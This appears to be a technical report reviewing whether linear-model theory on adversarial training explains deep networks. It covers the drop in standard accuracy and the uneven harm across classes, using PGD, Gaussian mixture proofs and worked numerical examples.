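# Whether the accuracy costs of adversarial training in linear models, and their uneven spread across classes, also appear in deep networks on real data

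## Adversarial training and the two costs in question

Adversarial training trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, to give the right answer even after someone has made small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Researchers have long suspected that this protection has accuracy costs. The classifier may do worse on average on unaltered inputs, and some classes may lose far more accuracy than others. For simple linear classifiers, theorists have proved both costs under stated assumptions. Deep neural networks, the many-layered models that do most practical image recognition, are not linear, and photographs do not satisfy the proofs' assumptions. We therefore need evidence to tell whether the proofs are still a good guide to these networks, and exact definitions to interpret that evidence.

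### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would still give it the original label, but the classifier gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007 on the internal scale of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a human eye, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon (see the caption in *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey of such attacks).

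Linear classifiers can have this weakness too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work from 2004 that demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. Attackers can also exploit the weakness without access to the image file. NIST describes researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, choosing up or down according to the sign of its weight, all the shifts change the sum in the same direction. The total change is ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With an average weight of 0.1 and shifts of 8/255 (about 3% of the range from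 black to full brightness), each input changes the sum by about 0.003, and together they change it by about 9.6. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its ups and downs largely cancel.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

A defence needs a stated limit on how much an attacker may change an input. The meaning of this limit, called the perturbation radius, ε, depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. An ℓ∞ perturbation may change every coordinate by up to ε. An ℓ2 perturbation has a total Euclidean length of at most ε, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. Radii in the two norms are not interchangeable. For example, changing all 3,072 coordinates of a small colour picture by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.7, well outside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

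Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

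Here x is an input, y its correct label, 𝒟 the distribution they come from and δ the attacker's change. The inner problem is to attack the model by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to train the model by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. Recent work such as *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) still starts from this objective, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes adversarial training as the most effective and practical route to robust deep networks.

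For a deep network nobody has a formula for the inner maximum, so in practice a search stands in for it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, and takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

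The search begins at a random point within the radius. At each step it recomputes the gradient, moves every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss, and applies the projection Π, which returns any coordinate outside the permitted region to its edge. For small colour pictures, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 units, so without the projection it could end up outside the radius. The training procedure then updates the parameters on the altered pictures, with their correct labels, and starts a new search for the next batch. Each update therefore takes several times as much computation as in ordinary training.

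PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They took this as a sign that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. TRADES, a common variant of the training objective, splits the errors under attack into errors on unaltered inputs and errors that appear only because an input lies close to the boundary between classes, and balances the two.

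### Measuring the costs

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy would ideally be the share it classifies correctly under every change within the radius, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust models, point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. In this report, robust accuracy therefore means the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the radius. This is an upper bound on the ideal figure, since a better attack might succeed where the ones tried failed.

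A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a standard accuracy of 87.3%, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the inputs that withstood the earlier ones.

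The accuracy cost of adversarial training is standard accuracy after ordinary training minus standard accuracy after adversarial training. Both are measured on unattacked inputs, so the cost does not include changes in robust accuracy.

To measure how harm is spread across classes, one has to compute standard and robust accuracy for each class. Accuracy disparity is the gap in standard accuracy between classes, and robustness disparity is the gap in robust accuracy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, treat equality on each measure as a separate goal and call the problem of meeting both "robust fairness". Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, study only the gap in standard accuracy and describe the gap in robust accuracy as "orthogonal" to it.

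A toy example in *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) shows that a classifier can be equally accurate on two groups but less robust on one of them. The classifier labels every point correctly, yet 70% of one group and 30% of the other lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker with a fixed budget to push them across. A second boundary also classifies every point correctly but leaves 30% of each group within the attacker's reach.

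The same thing can happen when training changes. In the invented example below, two classes have the same number of test images, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Standard accuracy, class A | Standard accuracy, class B | Accuracy disparity | Robust accuracy, class A | Robust accuracy, class B | Robustness disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 93 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
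| Adversarial training, version 1 | 90 | 78 | 12 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Adversarial training, version 2 | 88 | 86 | 2 | 65 | 40 | 25 |

Version 1 multiplies the accuracy disparity by six and leaves the robustness disparity unchanged. Version 2 widens the robustness disparity instead. Accuracy falls by 10 points in version 1 and 7 points in version 2, but you can't tell from these drops which disparity has widened.

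A class's robust accuracy equals its standard accuracy minus its fragile share, which is the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly when unaltered but incorrectly under attack. Two classes can differ in standard accuracy, fragile share, or both, and if they differ in both, the differences can cancel out in robust accuracy. A low robustness disparity is not always good, because a model that fails on every attacked input in every class has a robustness disparity of zero.

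### Why the theory begins with linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes the weighted sum w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and assigns the class +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its decision boundary is a straight line for inputs with two coordinates and a flat surface for inputs with more. The inner maximum can be computed without a search, because the worst permitted change moves the weighted sum towards the wrong answer by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker, or ε times the Euclidean length of w for an ℓ2 attacker.

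The usual companion is a Gaussian mixture, a data model in which each class is a normally distributed cloud of points around its own mean. A weighted sum of jointly normal coordinates is itself normal, so a class's error rate is the area under one tail of a bell curve. For class +1 with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (which records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction), the two error rates are

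$$\text{standard}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^{\top}\mu+b}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right),\qquad \text{robust}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^{\top}\mu+b-\varepsilon\|w\|_{*}}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the area of the bell curve to the left of a point and ‖w‖\* is the size of w just described. Take a single coordinate, class means at +2 and −2, a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at 0. The standard error is 2.3% for each class. An attacker with a radius of 0.5 raises it to 6.7%.

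Theorists use this setting mainly because it gives exact formulas. They can find the best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier, subtract one error rate from the other, and see which quantity in the formula is responsible for the difference. A second reason, which Hu and colleagues note, is that when both clouds have the same covariance, the best possible ordinary and robust rules are both linear, so considering only linear classifiers excludes neither. Hu and colleagues also assume unlimited data, which removes sampling noise.

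Unequal treatment of classes requires some asymmetry between them, and the theory has concentrated on differences in size and in spread. The imbalance ratio R is the number of majority-class examples for each minority-class example. In the one-coordinate case above, if the class at −2 outnumbers the class at +2 by nine to one, the boundary with the fewest total errors shifts from 0 to 0.55, towards the minority. The minority's error rate becomes 7.3% and the majority's 0.5%, an accuracy disparity of almost 7 points before any adversarial training. Xu and colleagues instead keep the classes equal in size and give one a wider spread. This makes it a hard class, meaning one with a high error rate even after ordinary training.

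### The image collections

Most of the experiments use three public collections. MNIST has 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and even linear classifiers do well on it. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images, so R = 1 unless an experimenter removes some. ImageNet is far larger. Its 2012 version has 1,000 object classes and about 1.4 million annotated images from Flickr and other search engines (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

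The usual radius differs between datasets. Croce and colleagues use ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST, nearly a third of the full range from black to white. Such a large radius is possible because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

### What it would mean for a linear result to carry over

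There are good reasons both to expect and to doubt that the linear results carry over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. If so, a linear model captures the relevant behaviour. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, similarly proposed a small artificial data model to explain what happens in real networks. But Goodfellow and colleagues also stressed that a large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around each training point and still separates the classes, which a linear classifier cannot do. Mądry and colleagues illustrated this with a straight line that separates two sets of points but cuts through the boxes of permitted changes around them, where a more winding boundary would pass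 between the boxes. Whether the linear results carry over therefore depends largely on whether training finds such a boundary.

"Carrying over" can mean three things, each stricter than the one before. The weakest is agreement in direction. If a theorem implies that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy or widens accuracy disparity, it should do the same in a deep network on real data. This is worth checking, but a network can easily pass the test for the wrong reason. For example, Xu and colleagues raise the possibility that gaps between classes might widen merely because average accuracy has fallen.

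Agreement in size is a stricter test than agreement in sign. A linear model that implies a loss of half a point is a poor guide to a network that loses ten, even though the sign is right. Comparing sizes requires care, because a radius of 8/255 has meaning in a Gaussian mixture only relative to the distance between the class means and the spread within each class. In addition, the theorems compare the best possible classifiers given unlimited data, whereas an experiment compares two networks trained by a particular procedure on a finite training set.

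The strictest test is agreement in response, meaning that the effect in the network changes as the theorem implies when an experimenter changes one of the theorem's assumptions. If, in a proof, accuracy disparity results from class imbalance, then training the same network at R = 1, 2, 5 and 10 should change the disparity accordingly. Experimenters can also vary the spread of each class, the norm and radius of the attack, the number of training examples, the flexibility of the classifier, and the tails of the data (a heavy-tailed distribution has far more extreme values than a normal one). A network might match a linear model in direction and size at one setting and still fail this test, for instance if its disparity arose because cats are harder to recognise than ships and hardly changed with R.

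## What linear models prove about average accuracy

In a linear model, adversarial training lowers average accuracy by changing the weight the classifier gives each input feature. The proofs use a formula for the largest harmful change an attacker can make to a weighted sum.

### The worst attack on a weighted sum

Let the correct label y be +1 or −1. The margin of a linear classifier on an input x is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. If an attacker adds a change δ, the margin changes by y(w·δ). The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value that w·z can take when z has size at most 1. An attacker with radius ε can therefore lower the margin by exactly ε‖w‖\*:

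$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w^{\top}(x+\delta)+b\big)=y\big(w^{\top}x+b\big)-\varepsilon\|w\|_{*}$$

The dual norm ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm) for an ℓ∞ attacker and the Euclidean length of w for an ℓ2 attacker. In general, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The worst-case attack reduces every input's margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖\*, so the robust error is the share of inputs with a margin of ε‖w‖\* or less.

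Now take two equally common Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. By symmetry the best boundary passes through the origin, so b = 0. In both classes the margin is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). The best ordinary rule maximises the first ratio below, and the best robust rule maximises the second:

$$\frac{w^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\qquad\qquad\frac{w^{\top}\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_{*}}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

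The first ratio is the rule's signal-to-noise ratio, and the rule's standard error is Φ of minus that ratio. Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy if the weights that maximise the second ratio leave the first below its maximum.

### Strong and weak features

Tsipras and colleagues designed a data model in which this happens. One strong feature equals the correct label with probability p (say 95%) and the opposite label otherwise. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean only slightly on the side of the correct label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.04. Each one alone indicates the right class only 51.6% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it indicates the right class more than 99.99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

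An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.08 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.04 to −0.04. The average of the weak features then points to the wrong class almost every time. The strong feature is still as reliable as before, because its values are +1 and −1 and the attack is too small to change their sign.

Suppose a classifier puts a weight of size a on a feature whose mean lies m towards the correct side. The feature adds a × m to the average margin, but by the dual-norm formula, an ℓ∞ attacker can subtract a × ε. If m is below ε, the feature lowers the average margin under attack and also adds noise, so the best weight for robust training is zero.

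Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training sets these weights to zero in a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier whose loss penalises small margins. The classifier then has standard and robust accuracy of p at any radius below 1. Ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. When p is 95%, adversarial training therefore lowers standard accuracy by more than 4 points.

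They also prove a limit that holds for any classifier on these data. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p) when the attack radius is at least twice the weak features' mean. For example, if p is 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. This is because the attacker can give one class's weak features exactly the distribution that the other class's normally have, so any accuracy a classifier gains from those features turns into errors under attack.

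The cut-off at ε also appeared in a linear classifier that Tsipras and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.2 gave weight only to pixels whose correlation with the label was above a threshold, and the sum of the absolute weights fell from 41 to 14. Ordinary training on only a few of the most correlated pixels made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did.

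### A worked Gaussian example

Hu and colleagues made every feature Gaussian and allowed more than one strong feature. In their numerical example, 4 strong features each have a mean of 1 and 48 weak features each have a mean of 0.5. The features are independent with variance 1, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change each one by up to 0.75. We assume the two classes are equal in size.

The best ordinary rule weights each feature in proportion to its mean. Its signal-to-noise ratio is √(4 × 1² + 48 × 0.5²) = 4, which gives an error of Φ(−4), or about 0.003%. The radius is larger than the mean of each weak feature, so the best robust rule ignores all 48 of them and weights the other four equally. This lowers the signal-to-noise ratio to √4 = 2 and raises the error to Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. The error rises by the same amount in both classes.

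For smaller radii we need a more general formula. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show how to find the best linear rule against an ℓ∞ attacker when features are independent and have equal variance. One moves every mean towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, and uses the results as weights. This operation is called soft thresholding. Applied to the 52 features, it gives these figures:

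| Radius ε | Weight of a weak feature relative to a strong one | Standard error of the robust rule | Robust error of the robust rule | Robust error of the ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.004% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.027% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 89.4% |

Standard accuracy falls unevenly as the radius grows. Raising the radius from 0.4 to 0.5 multiplies the standard error by more than 80, because the weak features lose their remaining weight. The error is the same at 0.75 as at 0.5, because the four strong features still have equal weights. But the robust rule's advantage under attack keeps growing, from 15 points to more than 58.

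### Why a change of direction costs accuracy

Hu and colleagues prove a general version for any two class means and any shared covariance. If the classes are equal in size and the best robust weights point in a different direction from the best ordinary weights, adversarial robustness lowers standard accuracy on both classes.

To see why, let μ be half the difference between the class means, u the best ordinary weights and v the best robust weights. The best ordinary weights satisfy Σu = μ. Now rescale the space so that the noise is equal in all directions, by writing u′ = Σ^½u and v′ = Σ^½v. The signal-to-noise ratio of the ordinary rule is then the length of u′, and the ratio of the robust rule is

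$$\frac{v^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}=\frac{v'^{\top}u'}{\|v'\|_2}\le\|u'\|_2$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds v′·u′ by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The two sides are equal only if u′ and v′ point in the same direction. Otherwise the ratio is smaller and the error is higher.

The same step gives the size of the drop. The product v′·u′ equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so robust training multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by that cosine. In the example with 52 features, the ratio falls from 4 to 2, so the cosine is one half and the angle is 60 degrees. Smaller angles lower the ratio much less, by only 1.5% when the weights turn by 10 degrees.

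The loss in standard accuracy cannot be negative, because by definition no rule beats the best ordinary rule on unaltered inputs. The theorem also shows that any change of direction lowers that accuracy, and that equal-sized classes lose the same amount. If adversarial training raises a network's standard accuracy, as it can when training examples are scarce, this theorem cannot explain the gain.

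### Cases with no cost

The cost disappears when the best robust and ordinary weights point the same way, which happens in three known cases.

One is an ℓ2 attack on two equal-sized spherical Gaussian classes, meaning classes with independent features of equal variance. The dual norm is then the Euclidean length of w, and with a variance of 1 so is the standard deviation of the margin. Dividing one by the other leaves a constant:

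$$\frac{w^{\top}\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_2}=\frac{w^{\top}\mu}{\|w\|_2}-\varepsilon$$

Subtracting a constant does not change which weights are best. In the 52-feature example, an ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 3 raises the ordinary rule's error from 0.003% to 16%, but that rule is still the best one under attack.

Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier, including a deep network, has a lower robust error in this case. They use a fact about Gaussian distributions: of all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. Under attack, the region where a classifier errs expands in this way, so a flat boundary keeps the increase in error smallest. The result that the ordinary and robust rules coincide depends on the classes being equal in size.

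Adversarial training also doesn't reduce standard accuracy when the means are equal in size in every coordinate, because soft thresholding then shrinks all the weights by the same proportion and leaves their direction unchanged. For example, 16 independent features with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 give a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, the same as the 4 strong and 48 weak features. But training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.75 now leaves standard accuracy unchanged, and the robust error is 16% instead of 31%. The loss of standard accuracy therefore depends on having features of unequal strength, and you can't predict it from the ordinary error rate and the radius alone.

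Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) derive the exact condition under which adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks of size ε loses no accuracy in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*. If the features are independent, all nonzero means must have the same absolute value, and that value must be above ε. They call this symmetry "unimaginable to hold in practice". They find the same condition for data of any distribution when the loss is minus the margin and the Euclidean length of the weights is limited.

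In the third case, Hu and colleagues extend their analysis to heavy-tailed data using symmetric stable distributions, a family in which a weighted sum of independent draws keeps the same shape. The tail index α is lower when extreme values are more common. It is 2 for the normal distribution and 1 for the Cauchy distribution. With independent features of equal scale, the spread of the margin is proportional to the ℓα norm of the weights. If the dual of the attack norm is also the ℓα norm, the attack again subtracts a constant, and adversarial training does not reduce accuracy. This holds for ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian data and ℓ∞ attacks on Cauchy data.

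The Cauchy result arises because averaging Cauchy draws does not reduce their spread, so an ordinary classifier gains nothing by combining many weak features. The best ordinary classifier already uses only the features with the largest difference between the class means, so robust training discards nothing useful.

When none of these exceptions applies, Hu and colleagues prove that adversarial training lowers average accuracy if the features are independent and follow stable distributions with a tail index above 1. The proof excludes ℓ∞ attacks for technical reasons, although they expect the same result there. For Gaussian data, their change-of-direction theorem does cover ℓ∞ attacks.

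### How covariance changes the size of the cost

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also calculate how large the cost can be for an ℓ∞ attacker and two equal-sized Gaussian classes. Let M be the signal-to-noise ratio of the best ordinary rule, which is √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). At small radii,

$$\text{accuracy cost}\le\Phi\!\left(-M+\frac{2C\varepsilon^{2}}{M}\right)-\Phi(-M)$$

$$C=a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a-\frac{\|\Sigma^{-1}\mu\|_1^{2}}{M^{2}}$$

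where a lists the signs (+1, −1 or 0) of the best ordinary weights. With independent features, C is zero when the means are equal in size and grows as they become more unequal. In the 52-feature example it is 52 − 28²/16 = 3. When the features are independent and every mean is at least ε, there is also a lower bound proportional to Cε². Halving a small radius therefore cuts the cost to roughly a quarter.

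Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in theory at small radii, even though practical methods rarely produce them. This holds for the radii the theorem covers, but that range can be narrow. In the 52-feature example, the bound applies only up to a radius of about 0.29, where the accuracy loss is still tiny. The 2.3-point loss occurs at larger radii, where the weak features drop out of the classifier.

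Covariance affects how much accuracy the robust rule loses, partly through the overall spread of the classes. If we halve every standard deviation in the example but keep the means and the radius of 0.75, the ordinary rule's ratio rises to 8 and the robust rule's to 4, so the loss falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.003. The robust rule still discards the same 48 features, but the other four now separate the classes almost perfectly.

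The accuracy lost by using the robust rule also depends on which features are noisy. If we double the standard deviation of the weak features alone, the ordinary rule's error rises from 0.003% to 0.4%, while the robust rule's stays at 2.3% because it does not use them. The gap between the two falls to 1.9 points, and to 0.8 points at four times the original standard deviation. It shrinks because noisier weak features add less to the ordinary rule's accuracy.

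Correlations between features can create a cost even when all the means are equal. Take two features with a mean of 1, variances of 1 and 4, and a correlation of 0.75. The best ordinary rule gives the second feature a negative weight, although its mean is positive, because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the first. Its error is 14.3%. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.2 or more, the benefit of cancelling noise no longer outweighs the extra exposure to the attack. The best robust rule therefore uses only the first feature and has an error of 15.9%. Features of real images, such as neighbouring pixels, are often correlated, so their means alone are not enough to predict the cost.

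### The assumptions behind these proofs

All the error rates above assume unlimited data, so the cost cannot come from overfitting or from estimating the weights badly.

The Gaussian proofs also assume that both classes have the same covariance. When the covariances differ, the boundary with the best ordinary accuracy is generally curved, so comparing only linear classifiers can itself affect the result.

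These results assume two classes. Hu and colleagues note that with more classes, the decision regions become many-sided and the error rates generally have no exact formula. Dobriban and colleagues solve a case with three Gaussian classes whose means lie on a line. The best robust rule may then never predict the middle class, because an attacker with radius ε can push any point out of a region narrower than 2ε. For example, suppose three equal-sized classes have means at −1, 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attack radius is 0.3. Never predicting the middle class lowers the robust error from 56% to 49% but raises the standard error from 41% to 44%. With three classes, optimizing for robustness can therefore reduce standard accuracy even when the classes are equal in size and the attack is ℓ2.

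Finally, the theorems concern the best possible linear rules rather than the ones training produces. This makes little difference in the simplest setting, with two equal-sized spherical Gaussian classes and unlimited data. Dobriban and colleagues prove that minimising any strictly decreasing loss under attack in this setting gives the same weights as minimising the robust error itself, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

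## What linear models prove about unequal harm to classes

When two classes are equal in size and have the same covariance, adversarial training lowers their accuracy equally. Unequal harm comes mainly from the constant b, which sets where the boundary lies between the classes. If adversarial training moves the boundary towards one class, that class's error rises and the other's falls. Theorists have proved that this shift happens when the classes differ in spread or size, and that heavy tails can stop or reverse it.

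### Classes with different spreads

Xu and colleagues study two equally common Gaussian classes with d independent coordinates. Every coordinate has mean η in the hard class and −η in the easy class. The standard deviation is Kσ in the hard class and σ in the easy class, with K greater than 1. The attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε (an ℓ∞ attack), where ε is less than η.

All the coordinates are equally informative, so the best ordinary and robust linear rules both give them equal weights. Both rules add up the coordinates and compare the sum with a threshold, and only the threshold differs. For the best ordinary rule, the error rates are

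$$\text{easy}=\Phi\!\left(A-K\sqrt{A^{2}+q}\right),\qquad \text{hard}=\Phi\!\left(-KA+\sqrt{A^{2}+q}\right)$$

$$A=\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,\eta}{(K^{2}-1)\,\sigma},\qquad q=\frac{2\ln K}{K^{2}-1}$$

The hard class has the higher error whenever K is above 1.

The worst attack moves every coordinate by ε towards the other class. Robust training therefore solves the ordinary problem for classes with means of ±(η − ε), so its threshold follows from replacing η with η − ε. Let B be the value of A after this replacement. On unaltered inputs, which lie further from the boundary than attacked ones, the robust rule has standard errors of

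$$\text{easy}=\Phi\!\left(B-K\sqrt{B^{2}+q}-\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{hard}=\Phi\!\left(-KB+\sqrt{B^{2}+q}-\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon}{K\sigma}\right)$$

Xu and colleagues prove that the hard class's error is higher than under the ordinary rule and that the easy class's error is lower.

The best threshold is the point between the classes where their two bell curves are equally high. When an attack pushes the classes together, both curves rise at the old threshold, but the easy class's curve is narrower, so it is steeper there and rises more. Attacked inputs from the easy class now outnumber those from the hard class there, so moving the threshold towards the hard class corrects more errors than it causes.

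Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two coordinates, class means of (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and a radius of 0.5. The sum of the coordinates averages 4 in the hard class and −4 in the easy class. By the formulas, robust training moves the threshold from −0.56 to −0.35, with these results:

| Rule | Standard error, easy class | Standard error, hard class | Robust error, easy class | Robust error, hard class |
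|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.76% | 1.12% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Robust | 0.50% | 1.48% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The accuracy gap between the classes grows from 0.37 to 0.98 percentage points, while the average standard error barely changes, from 0.94% to 0.99%. In this model, lower average accuracy therefore does not explain the wider gap. The hard class loses accuracy and also becomes less robust, with its robust error rising by a percentage point, while the easy class becomes more robust.

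The effect also occurs with ℓ2 attacks when the classes' spreads differ as in this example. An ℓ2 radius of 0.71 moves the threshold as far as the ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. For equal-sized spherical classes with the same spread, training against ℓ2 attacks does not reduce accuracy.

According to the theorem, adversarial training should make the easy class more accurate on unaltered inputs than ordinary training does. If every class in a network loses accuracy, the network therefore does not fit this model, even if the hard classes lose the most.

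### When both classes lose accuracy

Xu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, because every class in their deep networks lost accuracy. In an appendix, they add weak features whose means are below the attack radius. The robust rule discards these features, which lowers accuracy on both classes. The threshold still moves towards the hard class, which adds to that class's loss and offsets part of the easy class's. They prove that when weak features far outnumber strong ones, the hard class's error rises more than the easy class's.

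The earlier example with 4 strong and 48 weak features shows how the two effects combine. Let the variance of every feature be 1 in the easy class and 2 in the hard class, and keep the means at 1 and 0.5. The best linear rules then have these standard errors:

| Training radius | Easy class | Hard class | Accuracy disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0.037% | 0.054% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.034% | 0.63% | 0.6 |
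| 0.5 | 2.0% | 8.5% | 6.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 12.0% | 11.1 |

At a radius of 0.4, the weak features keep some weight, and the easy class still gains a little accuracy. At 0.5, their weight falls to zero, and both classes lose accuracy. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the direction of the weights stays the same and only the threshold moves, so the easy class recovers half of the accuracy it lost while the hard class loses more.

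Adding weak features makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because the easy class may now gain or lose accuracy, depending on how much the ordinary classifier relied on those features. The remaining testable prediction is that the hard class loses more accuracy than the easy class.

### Classes with different sizes

Hu and colleagues give both classes the same covariance matrix Σ and make one class R times as common as the other. Their theorem allows any two means and any ℓp attack. To shorten the formulas, put the origin halfway between the means, so that the minority's mean is μ and the majority's is −μ. The best ordinary rule then assigns an input x to the minority when

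$$2\,u^{\top}x>\ln R,\qquad\text{where }\ \Sigma u=\mu$$

The left side measures the evidence for the minority class. When the classes are the same size, ln R is zero and any positive evidence is enough for the minority label. As R grows, the evidence must be stronger.

The best robust rule has the same form, with weights v in place of u:

$$2\,v^{\top}x>\ln R,\qquad\text{where }\ \Sigma v=\mu-\varepsilon\,\partial\|v\|_{*}$$

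Here ∂‖v‖\* is the gradient of the dual norm, or a subgradient where the norm has a corner. For an ℓ∞ attacker and independent features of equal variance, this equation gives the soft-thresholding rule from the previous section. The robust weights are smaller than the ordinary ones, but the evidence they produce must still exceed the same ln R, so the boundary moves towards the minority class.

The class-wise error rates depend on three signal-to-noise ratios. Let M be the ordinary rule's ratio on unaltered inputs, S the robust rule's ratio on unaltered inputs, and T the robust rule's ratio under attack. Hu and colleagues' formulas then become

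$$\text{ordinary: }\Phi\!\left(-M\pm\frac{\ln R}{2M}\right),\qquad\text{robust: }\Phi\!\left(-S\pm\frac{\ln R}{2T}\right)$$

with the plus sign for the minority and the minus sign for the majority. The change from M to S comes from the weights' change of direction, and it can only raise errors in both classes. The change from M to T in the denominator raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's.

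Hu and colleagues call this second effect a reduction of norm, because M and T are also the sizes of u and v if the size of a vector w is √(wᵀΣw). T is always below M because an attack lowers the ratio of every rule, including the best one.

The earlier one-coordinate example (means of ±2, a standard deviation of 1 and R = 9) shows only the second effect, because the weights can't change direction when there is only one coordinate. Robust training with a radius of 0.5 moves the boundary from 0.55 to 0.73. This raises the minority's standard error from 7.3% to 10.2% and lowers the majority's from 0.5% to 0.3%.

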